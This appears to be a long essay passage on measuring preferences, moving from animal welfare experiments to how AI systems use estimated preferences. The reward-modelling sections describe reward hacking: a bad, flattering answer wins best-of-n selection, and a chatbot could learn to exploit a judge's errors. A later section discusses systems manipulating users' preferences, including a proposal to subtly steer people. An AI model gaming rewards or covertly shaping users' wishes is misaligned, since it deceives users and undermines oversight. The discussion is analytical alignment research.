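*Using economic techniques*, a conference abstract on four years of mink experiments, reports that the four measures mostly agreed but that a resource's baseline cost affected its elasticity. In the 2001 experiment, for instance, mink had to climb a two-metre vertical tunnel to reach the platform. Suppose the climb takes as much effort as pushing a 1 kg door. Raising the door's weight from 0.25 kg to 1 kg then raises the total effort only from the equivalent of 1.25 kg to 2 kg. If visits fall in inverse proportion to total effort, the true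 elasticity is −1, but a researcher who counts only the door will calculate −0.34 and the platform will look more like a necessity than it is.

Kirkden, Edwards and Broom (2003), in *A theoretical comparison of the consumer surplus and the elasticities of demand*, argue that elasticity ignores how much work an animal does to keep up its consumption. A mink that makes 20 visits a day to one compartment and two to another, however heavy the door, has an elasticity of zero for both but does ten times as much work for the first. Elasticity can also fail to distinguish how hard an animal will work to keep getting its preferred amount from how quickly it has had enough. They think consumer surplus is the more valid measure, although, like elasticity, it doesn't account for an animal's income, meaning the time and energy it has available.

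Consumer surplus seems the right measure for deciding what to put in a cage, because it estimates the total benefit of having a resource. The most effort an animal will make for a resource may be a better measure for detecting things it wants rarely but desperately, such as a nest just before laying. None of the measures shows what the animal feels. Dawkins (1990), in *From an animal's point of view*, argued that the effort an animal will make to reach or escape a situation is an index of how it feels about that situation, and that withholding something with inelastic demand is very likely to cause suffering. But people can want things without liking them much, so an animal might also work hard for something it barely enjoys.

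### Trading harm against reward

Other experiments test what an animal will put up with. This helps to distinguish a decision from a reflex, because a reflex should be the same whatever else the animal wants.

Hermit crabs live in empty snail shells and strongly prefer some kinds to others. Mirjam Appel and Robert Elwood gave crabs increasingly strong electric shocks inside their shells. *A History of Pain Studies and Changing Attitudes to the Welfare of Crustaceans* reports that the crabs first flinched at about the same voltage in preferred and less preferred shells, so the flinch looks like a reflex. But they abandoned a less preferred shell at about 15.0 volts on average and a preferred one only at 17.7.

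Elwood (2025) reviews this and similar work in *Changing priorities about protective shelters*. In one experiment, 95% of crabs left their shells in plain water, but only 41% did when the water smelled of a predator. In another, crabs that had received shocks but stayed in their shells were quicker to move into a new shell when researchers offered one, even a day later. Elwood argues that reflexes can't explain such changes, and that the changes are consistent with pain but don't prove it.

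The 2.7-volt difference shows how much more shock crabs will take to keep the better shell, but it doesn't measure how much more unpleasantness they will take. Nobody knows whether the step from 15 to 17.7 volts feels larger to a crab than the step from 12 to 15, or whether it feels like anything.

In *Motivational trade-offs and modulation of nociception in bumblebees*, Gibbons, Versace and colleagues (2022) let bees choose between two feeders with a 40% sugar solution and two with a solution of 10%, 20%, 30% or 40%. They then heated the first two feeders to 55°C, a harmful temperature. When all four feeders were equally sweet, heating the first two reduced their share of the bees' visits from 50% to 30%. The weaker the sugar in the cool feeders, the more the bees fed from the hot ones.

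Coloured squares marked the feeders, and over time the bees landed without feeding less often, apparently because they had learned to choose by colour or position instead of testing each feeder. Gibbons and colleagues conclude that the bees' brains, not just their sense organs, must have weighed heat against sugar. The key comparison only just reached statistical significance, and the heated test always came second, so a replication would be valuable.

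Trade-offs are good evidence that an animal has preferences, in the sense that it ranks outcomes. They are weaker evidence of feeling, since the nematode worm *C. elegans*, which has 302 neurons, also makes them. *Do Insects Have Emotions?* recommends similar caution about experiments in which bumblebees responded more readily to ambiguous signals after receiving unexpected sugar. The bees could have been optimistic, but a stronger drive to feed would also explain the result.

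### Choosing a painkiller

An animal in pain might learn to choose food that relieves the pain. Danbury, Weeks and colleagues (2000), in *Self-selection of the analgesic drug carprofen by lame broiler chickens*, tested this on broilers, chickens bred for meat, which often go lame. They taught lame and healthy birds to tell apart two feeds of different colours, one containing the painkiller carprofen. Lame birds ate more of the drugged feed than healthy birds did, and the proportion of drugged feed they ate rose with the severity of their lameness.

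The drug seems to help chickens. In *Effect of carprofen on lameness in broiler chickens* (1999), lame birds took about 34 seconds to complete an obstacle course without the drug and 18 seconds with it, while healthy birds took about 11 seconds either way. The feeding result is less certain. In *Thermal nociception as a measure of non-steroidal anti-inflammatory drug effectiveness*, Caplen, Baker and colleagues (2013) point out that birds varied in how much they ate, and that lame birds did not have more carprofen in their blood at the end of the trial. *Effects of carprofen, meloxicam and butorphanol on broiler chickens' performance in mobility tests* reports that a 2011 study by Siegel and colleagues failed to replicate the finding.

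If the original result is correct, lame chickens want something that the drug provides. Pain relief is the obvious candidate, and the birds' choice of feed is stronger evidence of pain than limping, which might have a purely mechanical cause. But a bird could also choose the drugged feed because it has learned that eating feed of that colour makes it easier to reach the water.

Groening, Venini and Srinivasan (2017), in *In search of evidence for the experience of pain in honeybees*, let bees choose between plain sugar solution and sugar solution with morphine. Some bees had a clip pinching one leg, and others had lost the end of a leg. All groups, including uninjured bees, took about 30% of their drink from the morphine feeder. Bees with an amputation drank more morphine than healthy bees, but only because they drank more of everything, perhaps to fuel an immune response.

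This doesn't support the idea that the injured bees were seeking relief, but it doesn't show that they felt no pain either. Morphine tastes bitter, the clip may not have pinched hard enough, and a bee might be in pain without connecting the relief to a particular feeder.

### Fitting rewards to animals' movements

Inverse reinforcement learning can infer what an animal wants from its ordinary movements instead of special tests. In 2018, Shoichiro Yamaguchi and colleagues applied it to the worm *C. elegans* on a surface that was warmer at one end. Well-fed worms head for the temperature they grew up at, and starved worms avoid it. The rewards that best explained the fed worms' paths depended on both the temperature and how fast it was changing, while those for starved worms depended only on the temperature.

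The reward function usefully summarizes what the worms do and suggests which signals their nervous systems use. But the same method would recover a reward function from a heat-seeking robot, so finding one is not evidence of a felt desire.

An animal's goals can change within an hour. To account for this, Zoe Ashwood, Aditi Jha and Jonathan Pillow developed a version of inverse reinforcement learning in 2022 in which the reward is a time-varying mixture of several maps of the environment. They fitted it to recordings of mice in a dark labyrinth, where some of the mice were thirsty and could get water at one spot. In 2025, Jingyang Ke and colleagues presented SWIRL, which models a mouse as switching between goals, such as getting water, returning home and exploring, and making choices that also depend on its recent history. SWIRL predicted parts of the recordings not used for fitting better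 than models without this history did.

The recovered rewards predicted new behaviour only in a limited sense, because the held-back movements came from the same maze. A harder test would be to move the water, let the mice find it again, and see whether the old rewards predict their new routes. Allowing rewards to change over time also makes it easier to mistake learning for a change in what a mouse wants. A mouse that starts running straight to the water may have become thirstier, or it may have learned the way.

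### Imagining being an animal

People who care for animals often imagine being the animal instead of using these methods. Anyone who imagines standing in a shed at −5°C will want a heater, but a hen with all her feathers may not. Human senses can also mislead. In the bumblebee experiment, the squares that looked pink to the researchers were blue to a bee's eyes.

Evidence on how well people read animals is mixed. In 2022, Jasmin Greenall and colleagues played the calls of six kinds of hoofed animal to 1,024 people from 48 countries. Depending on the species, listeners correctly judged whether the animal was calm or agitated 49% to 59% of the time, and whether its emotion was positive or negative 33% to 68% of the time. Guessing would be right about half the time. People more familiar with animals did better.

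Many owners believe that their dog looks guilty when it has done something wrong. In 2009, Alexandra Horowitz had owners forbid their dogs to eat a treat and then leave the room. She controlled whether the dog ate the treat and what the owner was told. The dogs showed the guilty look when their owners scolded them, whether or not they had eaten the treat. In a 2025 study, Holly Molinaro and Clive Wynne edited videos so that the same dog behaviour looked like a response to different events. Viewers judged the dog's mood more by the event than by what the dog did. They seem to have imagined how they would feel in its place.

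The opposite mistake is to deny states that animals do have, which the primatologist Frans de Waal called anthropodenial. Observers may miss an animal's pain because, as Caplen and colleagues note, prey animals such as chickens may hide signs of it that predators could notice. It is also a mistake to require language as evidence of feelings. Rats and pigs can learn to press a lever when they seem to feel anxious, and they still press it when something new causes the anxiety. This resembles reporting a feeling, though the animals might be responding to an unconscious state.

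Imagination is probably most useful for suggesting what to test. Someone who imagines being a caged hen about to lay might think of offering a nest box, and the hen's willingness to work for one can confirm the guess. Without a test, imagination is more reliable for things that harm humans and hens in similar ways, such as a broken leg, than for preferences about light, company or living space.

### Weighing one species against another

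A demand test can show that a hen wants a nest box as much as she wants food after 20 hours without eating, but not whether the nest box matters more to her than a softer bed matters to a person. Comparing how much effort each makes can't show this either, because effort also depends on strength. A bull can push a heavier door than a mink can, even if the bull wants what is behind it no more than the mink does.

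One way to compare how strongly different species want things is Tomasik's analogy of an election in the brain, where both the winning margin and the number of voters count. If every neuron votes, a mouse has about 70 million voters and a person about 86 billion. A mouse's wish to escape scalding water might win by 90 percentage points, a net 63 million votes. A person's wish to stay up and answer a comment might win by only 10 points, but that would be a net 8.6 billion votes, more than 130 times the mouse's margin.

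Few people would accept this conclusion, and Tomasik doesn't commit himself to it. He describes the scalding-water election as large because it draws in many neurons, so the electorate may be only the neurons that take part in a decision, and nobody knows how to count those. He also considers a mind in which a fault reverses the emotional centre's verdict before it reaches the motivational centre, so that the creature seeks out suffering. No test of choice or effort could detect this fault. In such a case, he would give most weight to what the voters felt, rather than to the result of the rigged election.

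Total neuron counts are easy to look up but are a doubtful measure of how much an animal can feel. African elephants have about three times as many neurons as people, but nearly all of them are in the cerebellum, which mainly coordinates movement. About 80% of human neurons are there too, and people with severe damage to it remain conscious. In a 2022 report for Rethink Priorities, a research organisation, Adam Shriver argued that neuron counts should not be the only stand-in for moral weight, partly because there is little evidence that more neurons make an experience more intense.

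In 2023, Rethink Priorities published its own estimates of welfare ranges, from a project led by the philosopher Bob Fischer. A welfare range is the distance between the best and worst states an animal can experience. The team searched the scientific literature for evidence of more than 90 traits that might be relevant, such as play, anxiety-like behaviour and responses to painkillers. They fed the results into several models that count the traits in different ways, and adjusted for the chance that the species feels nothing.

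| Animal | Neurons, as a share of a person's | Welfare range (person = 1), middle estimate | 90% range of estimates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pig | 0.03 | 0.52 | 0.005 to 1.03 |
| Chicken | 0.003 | 0.33 | 0.002 to 0.87 |
| Octopus | 0.006 | 0.21 | 0.004 to 1.47 |
| Honeybee | 0.00001 | 0.07 | 0 to 0.46 |

Suppose going without a nest box lowers a hen's welfare by 10% of her welfare range. By the middle estimate, the total loss for 10,000 hens would equal that of about 330 people each losing their entire welfare range for the same length of time. If we used neuron counts instead, it would equal that of about three people.

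The most serious objection to the welfare ranges is that the traits may indicate whether an animal feels anything but not how intensely it feels. An animal that doesn't play, learn or use tools might have fewer kinds of feelings than one that does, but much more intense ones. Researchers have also looked for far more traits in pigs than in silkworms, so some low estimates may partly reflect a lack of studies. The project also assumes that welfare consists only of pleasant and unpleasant experience, which leaves out any preferences that are not about experience.

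Using only the middle estimates would hide most of the uncertainty, since the highest plausible value for a chicken is more than 400 times the lowest. The alternatives also rest on assumptions. Giving every species the same welfare range, as the equal-range rule does for people, assumes that a bee's worst moment is as bad as a person's, and ignoring animals assumes that their range is zero. Some decisions don't depend on the welfare range. A farmer who can afford either nest boxes or litter for her hens, but not both, needs to know only which they want more, because a hen's welfare range would multiply the value of both by the same amount.

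## How should an AI system use estimated preferences?

A farmer who chooses nest boxes over litter acts once on her estimate of what her hens prefer, and she can watch how they respond. An AI system may act on its estimate millions of times, and it can search through options nobody considered when collecting the data. A developer can have the system maximise its best estimate, track its uncertainty, or combine several kinds of evidence. Another proposal is to build a utility function from preferences found in the person's own thinking.

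### Maximising one estimate

In reinforcement learning from human feedback, developers fit one reward model to raters' comparisons, then train a language model to produce answers that score highly. Best-of-n sampling is a simpler way to use the same reward model. The language model writes n answers, and the system keeps the highest-scoring one.

*Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) gives an example in which a language model has three possible answers to a prompt. It gives the good answer (true quality 0.9) 49% of the time, the mediocre one (0.6) 49% of the time and the bad one (0.4) 2% of the time. The reward model mostly follows quality but also rewards an irrelevant feature that is strongest in the bad answer, so it scores the bad answer highest, at 0.64, compared with 0.62 for the good one and 0.48 for the mediocre one. The feature could be flattery,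 which participants in the PRISM-X experiment also rewarded.

This reward model looks fine in ordinary use because it ranks the good answer above the mediocre one, and only about 4% of random pairs include the bad answer. The results change as n grows.

| Answers to choose from | Average score from the reward model | Average true quality | Chance of getting the bad answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.55 | 0.74 | 2% |
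| 4 | 0.61 | 0.84 | 8% |
| 100 | 0.64 | 0.47 | 87% |

Selecting from a few answers helps because it mostly removes mediocre ones. With 100 answers to choose from, there is usually a bad one that the reward model scores far too high, and that one gets chosen, even though the reward model is as accurate as before.

Every estimate equals the true value plus an error, so picking the highest estimate favours answers with large positive errors. If true values and errors are independent and follow normal distributions with equal variance, answers that score 4 points above the mean are really about 2 points above it on average, so more selection still helps. The outcome is worse if very large errors are more common than in a normal distribution. According to *Take Goodhart Seriously* (2025), as extreme errors become more common relative to extreme true values, further optimisation first becomes useless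 and then harmful.

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured this effect in language models. Human ratings are expensive, so they had a reward model with 6 billion parameters play the part of the raters and treated its scores as the truth. They trained smaller reward models on its comparisons and used those to select or train answers. As they optimised harder, the true score rose and then fell. For best-of-n, it followed the formula

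true improvement = d × (a − b × d)

where a and b are constants that depend on the reward model, and d measures how far selection has moved the answers from what the language model usually writes. (It is the square root of log n − (n − 1)/n.) With a = 1 and b = 0.25, for example, the best of 6 answers improves the true score by about 0.74, the best of about 150 by 1, and the best of about 22,000 by only 0.75.

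Larger reward models and more comparisons gave better results. Developers commonly penalise a language model for moving away from its original behaviour, but in these experiments the penalty only had the same effect as stopping the training earlier. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found a similar rise and fall when developers trained directly on comparisons, without a separate reward model. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), a survey, reports that retraining the reward model on new feedback slows the decline but helps less each time.

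*Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) examines how much optimisation a given amount of data can support. In its mathematical model, the best achievable gain grows roughly with the square root of log M, where M is the number of comparisons, and the distance a system should move from its original behaviour grows with log M. If the gain were exactly proportional to that square root, doubling the gain from 1,000 comparisons would take a trillion comparisons. In experiments with 600 to 300,000 comparisons, where a large reward model again stood in for people, the square-root formula fitted the best true scores closely, although log M without the square root fitted nearly as well for the smallest reward model.

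Checking answers against reality, where possible, avoids the problem. In an experiment in *Proof-Carrying Cognition* (2026), when a learned checker selected the answers, the true score peaked at about 512 candidates and fell to 0.10 at 2,048. Selecting answers by executing them kept improving the score, up to 0.83. A computer can't use this kind of test to find out whether Ana wanted her breakfast.

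Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, argue that a sufficiently capable system pursuing a fixed, imperfect objective about outcomes tends to cause a catastrophe. They prove this under stated conditions. Under the same conditions, simple or even random behaviour is safe, and limiting the system's capabilities by the right amount gives valuable results. The best-of-4 row in the table is a small example of such a limit. A developer who can't measure true quality can't easily tell that 4 is better than 100.

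### Keeping the uncertainty

A system that simply maximises its best estimate of what someone wants makes no use of its uncertainty about that estimate. In an assistance game, a person and a machine act in the same environment and share a reward that depends on something only the person knows, such as which breakfast she wants. The machine starts with a probability for each possibility and updates these probabilities as she acts. Its payoff is her actual reward rather than its estimate of that reward, so it can gain by learning more about what she wants. Dylan Hadfield-Menell and colleagues developed this idea in *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2016).

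Ana's colleague picked A three times and B once, so an assistant put the probability that she prefers A at 0.88. A right choice scores 1 and a wrong one scores 0. If the assistant chooses A immediately, its expected score is 0.88. If it asks her first and she answers correctly, it scores 1 minus a penalty for asking. Asking is therefore better whenever the penalty is less than 0.12.

The value of asking rises with the stakes. If a right choice is still worth 1 but a wrong one is worth −20 instead of 0, choosing A immediately is worth 0.88 − 0.12 × 20 = −1.52, and asking is better if the act of asking subtracts less than 2.52. If a wrong choice is worth 0 but the answer would settle 100 similar breakfasts, and the assistant would otherwise learn nothing more, asking is worth 12 instead of 0.12.

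Asking helps much less when the answer is unreliable. If the colleague gives the right answer 90% of the time, asking raises the expected payoff only from 0.88 to 0.90. If she is right 80% of the time, asking doesn't help, because the assistant should choose A even if she says B. The assistant also has to estimate how much she minds being asked, which may be a lot more at midnight than when she is at her desk.

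People who know that a machine is learning from them may act differently too. A cook who normally starts with the onions might reach for the saffron first to show a helper which dish she is making. According to *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2018), a survey, the 2016 paper proved that the best way to act alone is not optimal in an assistance game. *An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update For Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Malik, Palaniappan and colleagues, 2018) solved larger games, in which the simulated human taught by example and the robot did better for her when it interpreted her actions as teaching.

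Solving these games exactly is very hard because the machine has to plan for every belief it might form. Malik and colleagues found a method that reduces the computation exponentially. *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* (2026) gives efficient algorithms for a version in which both players learn over repeated rounds. Even so, most early experiments had fewer than twenty possible goals.

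### Building houses in Minecraft

In *AssistanceZero*, Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues (2025) built an assistance game with more than 10^400 possible goals. A human player and an assistant build a house together in a version of the video game Minecraft, but only the human can see the blueprint. Both gain a point when either of them correctly places or removes a block, and both lose a point when either does so incorrectly.

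A standard reinforcement learning algorithm learned to do almost nothing, because early in training most of its guesses about where to put blocks were wrong. AssistanceZero instead trains a neural network to predict the blueprint and the human's next actions. The assistant uses these predictions to simulate possible moves before choosing one.

It also needs a simulated human to train with. The researchers recorded five people building houses and compared several ways of imitating them. Simulated humans that only maximised the reward predicted people's actions poorly. They finished about 80% of a house in three minutes, while the real people finished 25%. The best training partner combined imitation with planning.

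The researchers then compared this assistant with two trained by more common methods. One predicted what the human would do next and did it for her when it was confident, like an autocomplete tool. The other was that same system, trained further to imitate an expert helper.

| Assistant, working with a simulated human | House completed | Blocks the human placed or removed | Share of the house built by the assistant |
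|---|---|---|---|
| None | 90.0% | 245 | – |
| Predicts the human's next action | 89.8% | 240 | 2.3% |
| Imitates an expert helper | 90.4% | 241 | 2.9% |
| Trained in the assistance game | 92.6% | 179 | 26.0% |

Real people also needed fewer actions with the new assistant than on their own. They rated its helpfulness at 3.1 out of 5 on average, compared with 1.7 for the assistant that imitated an expert and 4.0 for a human expert. They were particularly impressed that it learned from corrections. When a player broke one or two misplaced blocks, the assistant often broke the others.

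This is good evidence that a machine can act usefully while unsure of a complicated goal. But the experiment did not fully compare the method with reinforcement learning from human feedback, which is hard to apply to this game. Every player also had a fixed blueprint from which the computer could calculate the true reward during training, and no such blueprint exists for what Ana wants from her life.

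Laidlaw and colleagues suggest training chatbots in a similar way. One language model would play a user with a hidden task, and another would judge whether the chatbot had completed it. Over a long conversation, the chatbot could benefit from asking questions, which training on single answers discourages. It would also gain less from fooling the user, since the judge would be given the real task. But the judge would be an imperfect reward model, so a chatbot trained hard to satisfy it could still learn to exploit its errors.

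### When the system is confident and wrong

In an assistance game, the machine asks when it is unsure, so this approach offers little protection if the machine is overconfident. An assistant that is 99.9% confident will put the value of asking at 0.001, even if its confidence comes from a bad model of the person. For example, assuming that the colleague chooses more consistently (β = 2 instead of 1) would raise the 0.88 to 0.98 and lower the assistant's estimate of the value of asking to 0.02.

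*Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (Lazarski and Fernández Fisac, 2026) describes a case in which a person can't correct a robot at all. The two take turns building one of two shapes from blocks. Two blocks are already stacked. The tall shape needs one more on top and one at the side, in either order. The low shape needs a block at the side and nothing more on the stack.

The robot assumes that the human acts as if she were building alone. She wants the low shape, but the robot begins 75% sure that she wants the tall one. She puts a block at the side. The robot thinks she would certainly do this if she wanted the low shape, and would do it half the time if she wanted the tall one. By Bayes' rule, the probability of the low shape rises from 0.25 to

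0.25 / (0.25 + 0.75 × 0.5) = 0.4

The robot still assigns a higher probability to the tall shape, so it puts a block on top and ruins her plan. Putting a block on top herself would have ruined it too. Whenever the robot starts with more than two-thirds probability on the wrong shape, nothing she does can keep the plan from being ruined, however rational the robot assumes her to be.

A robot that expects her to choose informative moves would get this right. It would reason that she could have shown she wanted the tall shape by putting a block on top, so the block at the side must mean she wants the low one. Other researchers worry that this reasoning is fragile, since people may not be trying to teach. If she wanted the tall shape but put the block at the side without thinking, this robot would build the wrong one. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac reply that the robot at least responds to what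 she does, which gives her more control over the result.

*The Specification Trap* (2025) raises the deeper objection that a machine in an assistance game assumes a person has a utility function and is uncertain only about which one. If Ana hasn't decided how to weigh pleasure against health, the machine will treat her hesitation as noise around a preference she hasn't formed yet. The objection seems right about the standard version of these games. A machine could in principle also allow for her having no settled preference, but someone would have to decide what it should do then.

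### Combining different kinds of evidence

A helper who has watched Ana choose, heard what she says and seen her send back an order should use all three. In 2020, Hong Jun Jeon, Smitha Milli and Anca Dragan proposed a way to do this, called reward-rational choice. It treats each piece of evidence as a softmax choice from some set of options:

P(choice) ∝ exp(β × expected reward of what the choice stands for)

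The symbol ∝ means "is proportional to". The softmax model can be applied to different kinds of behaviour by treating each as a choice from a set of options. Ben chose his route home from all those he could have taken. Someone who pushes a robot's arm further from a laptop chooses the new path over the one the arm was following. Someone who switches a machine off chooses stopping it over letting it continue. If Ana says "something light, please", she has chosen that phrase from others she could have used, and each phrase stands for the breakfasts it would probably lead to. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues note that researchers have extended the model in this way to comparisons, stated reward functions and spoken language.

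Bayes' rule then combines the evidence. The colleague's four choices gave odds of e², or about 7.4 to 1, that she prefers A. Suppose she now says she prefers B. If her statements have a β of 2, this divides the odds by e², and the probability that she prefers A drops from 0.88 to 0.5. If they have a β of 0.5, it drops only to 0.82. Someone therefore has to measure or assume β to decide how far to trust her words over her actions. The method can also give a wrong answer if it assumes the wrong set of options, as with the shopper who never saw the cheaper peanuts.

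An AI system can also use a simulated person's answer as weak evidence in the same calculation. In PRISM-X, digital twins given a participant's conversations put about 61% of pairs in the same order as the participant did. If a twin with that accuracy predicts that the colleague prefers B, the system should divide the odds that she prefers A by 0.61/0.39, or about 1.6, which lowers the probability from 0.88 to about 0.83. One more real choice would count for more, multiplying or dividing the odds by 2.7.

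Even this may give the twin too much influence. Some of its accuracy comes from information about what most people like, which the assistant may already have included in its starting probabilities. If the twin's prompt contains the colleague's four choices, using its answer counts those choices twice. A hundred answers from one twin also don't amount to a hundred pieces of evidence, because they tend to share the same errors. The assistant could treat a friend's guess about what the colleague would want in the same way, weighting it by how often the friend has been right about similar things.

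### Building a utility function from partial preferences

Stuart Armstrong, who proved with Sören Mindermann that behaviour alone can't determine what someone wants, has proposed using the comparisons people constantly make in their heads instead, such as "I'd rather be rich than poor" or "I don't want to walk down that alley in case I get mugged". He calls these partial preferences, because each compares situations in one respect and leaves everything else the same. We can't establish from the facts alone that these thoughts are the person's preferences. Armstrong proposes treating them that way as a normative assumption, of the kind his theorem shows we need.

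At any moment, a person has only a few such thoughts. To find more, a system would use one-step hypotheticals, which are short questions that don't take her far from her normal state of mind, such as "Would you rather have fruit or a pastry tomorrow?" An hour of argument about sugar wouldn't qualify, because it could create the preference it was meant to reveal. Some short questions bring up several preferences at once, and Armstrong would record each separately. For example, someone asked whether ten firefighters should risk their lives to save a medieval relic may think about history, worshippers' feelings and the firefighters' youth.

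Each partial preference has a weight, w, which is its strength. The system then looks for the utilities that fit all of them as well as possible, by minimising the sum of

w × (w − gap)²

over all partial preferences, where the gap is the utility of the preferred option minus that of the other. A strong preference calls for a large gap, and it also counts for more when preferences conflict.

For example, Ana prefers a pastry to fruit, fruit to porridge and a pastry to porridge, each with a weight of 1. No utilities fit all three weights exactly, because if the first two gaps are 1, the third must be 2. The rule gives gaps of 2/3, 2/3 and 4/3.

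The rule can also handle direct conflicts. Suppose Ana prefers the pastry to fruit with a weight of 3 because she loves butter, and prefers fruit with a weight of 2 because she cares about her health. The rule minimises 3 × (3 − x)² + 2 × (2 + x)², where x is the pastry's advantage, and gives x = 1. But Ana also has a meta-preference (a preference about her own preferences): she wishes she cared more about health and less about butter. If this has a weight of 1, it lowers the first weight to 2 and raises the second to 3. The rule then minimises 2 × (2 − x)² + 3 × (3 + x)², which gives x = −1, so the assistant orders fruit.

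Some preferences are about what kind of person to be, such as an honourable friend. Armstrong suggests that a system should be less willing to trade these off against everything else. He also gives less weight to preferences about extreme situations, where people's ordinary concepts may no longer apply. He wants the final result to be a single utility function mainly because he expects it to stay stable if a system modifies itself, whereas messier preferences might drift.

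Critics have asked how such preferences could apply to situations the person has never imagined. One gave the example of someone who values positive conscious experiences but doesn't know how to tell whether an arbitrary physical system has any. Armstrong had suggested that standard machine learning could largely solve this problem, but he agreed that it wasn't ready for cases like this. He sees such cases as part of another unsolved problem, how to connect the symbols in someone's mind to things in the world.

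Another critic argued that once we have chosen a model of a person and a procedure for combining her preferences, there are no "actual preferences" to check the result against. Armstrong largely agrees, and says he is constructing a utility function, not discovering one. He aims for an adequate result and thinks many different procedures would reach one. He argues that if everyone would recognize a proposed future as terrible, a capable system should be able to recognize this too and avoid that future. This is reassuring only if the system's idea of a terrible future matches ours in the cases that matter. The critic who raised the example of conscious experiences also worried that some people's meta-preferences are so bad that following them would lock in serious moral mistakes.

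Caspar Oesterheld proposed a more general construction in 2016. He begins with a simplified physical world, a grid of cells that change according to fixed rules, in which people and animals would be just patterns of cells. Bayes' rule then gives the probability that a pattern has a particular utility function:

P(utility function | pattern) ∝ P(pattern | utility function) × P(utility function)

If a pattern is three times as likely to arise in something that wants warmth as in something that wants cold, and both were equally likely beforehand, there is a 75% chance that something with that pattern wants warmth. In principle, we could infer preferences this way without first deciding which parts of the world count as people. But we would still need to say what something that wants warmth would look like, which requires assumptions about how wants lead to structure and behaviour. Armstrong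 and Mindermann's problem therefore also arises here, in a different form. Oesterheld presents his account as a first step towards making ethics precise, and a developer couldn't run it.

### Preferences that the system changes

All these methods have trouble when the system can influence the preferences it is trying to measure. Suppose Ana enjoys jazz at 6 out of 10 and pop at 3, but would enjoy pop at 8 and jazz at 2 if a music app played her pop every day for a year. The app should play jazz according to her present preferences, but it would have been right to change her according to the preferences she would have after the year of pop.

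*Constructive Alignment* (2026) points out that a system judged only by how well it satisfies expressed preferences can succeed either by respecting what people want or by changing it. In 2024, Micah Carroll and colleagues showed that methods which assume preferences are fixed can unintentionally reward a system for changing them. They compared eight definitions of alignment that allow for changing preferences, and found that each either permitted unwanted influence or was too cautious. For instance, requiring the app to follow Ana's present tastes would protect her from manipulation, but would also stop it from introducing her to music she would be glad to have found. Having a system plan less far ahead may help in some cases, because it then gets less reward from slow changes in someone's tastes.

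Armstrong's answer is for the system to estimate Ana's preferences at one fixed moment, using only questions unlikely to change them, so that it would gain nothing by making her easier to please. But he also expects that people told "this is what you really prefer" will often disagree, and suggests that the system might then subtly influence them to accept a utility function known to be safe. A critic replied that if people discovered the manipulation, they would trust the system less and resist more. Such influence would also give the system the kind of power over people's preferences that fixing the moment was meant to rule out.

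How a system changes someone's tastes matters. A friend who keeps offering Ana olives until she likes them also changes her tastes, but few people would object. She knows what the friend is doing and can refuse. An app that worked the same way, openly and with her agreement, would be much less worrying than one that had just found out which songs keep her listening.

### Are preferences the right target?

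Zhi-Xuan and colleagues think that developers should stop trying to match AI systems to preferences. People's preferences change and depend on context, and some values may not be comparable on a common scale. Expected utility theory also doesn't tell us which preferences are acceptable, so a cruel person can satisfy it as well as a kind one. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues accept learning a reward function for narrow tasks in which people are willing to trade one thing off against another. But they think a general assistant should be matched to the standards of its role, meaning what a good assistant ought to do. The people affected would negotiate and agree on these standards, which would differ between systems.

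Such standards clearly help where preferences are easy to exploit. A good assistant doesn't flatter someone just because she rates flattery highly, and a good pharmacist doesn't hand over whatever a customer craves most. The standards can also forbid manipulation directly, without anyone first having to decide whether Ana's earlier or later taste in music is the right one.

A defender of preferences could reply that if the people affected must agree on the standards, someone has to find out what those people would accept and how much each objection matters to them. This would bring back many of the problems of measuring and comparing preferences. The defender could also count people's considered judgements as preferences. The disagreement would then be mostly about which preferences to use, although Zhi-Xuan and colleagues would still insist that the reasons behind a judgement matter as well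 as the ranking it produces.

The two approaches are more compatible than this debate suggests, because a role usually limits what someone may do for a person and leaves the rest to that person's preferences. The standards for a good assistant might forbid it to strengthen Ana's craving for sugar and require it to ask before overriding her usual order. On an ordinary morning, the assistant would still need to estimate her preferences to choose between the pastry and the fruit.
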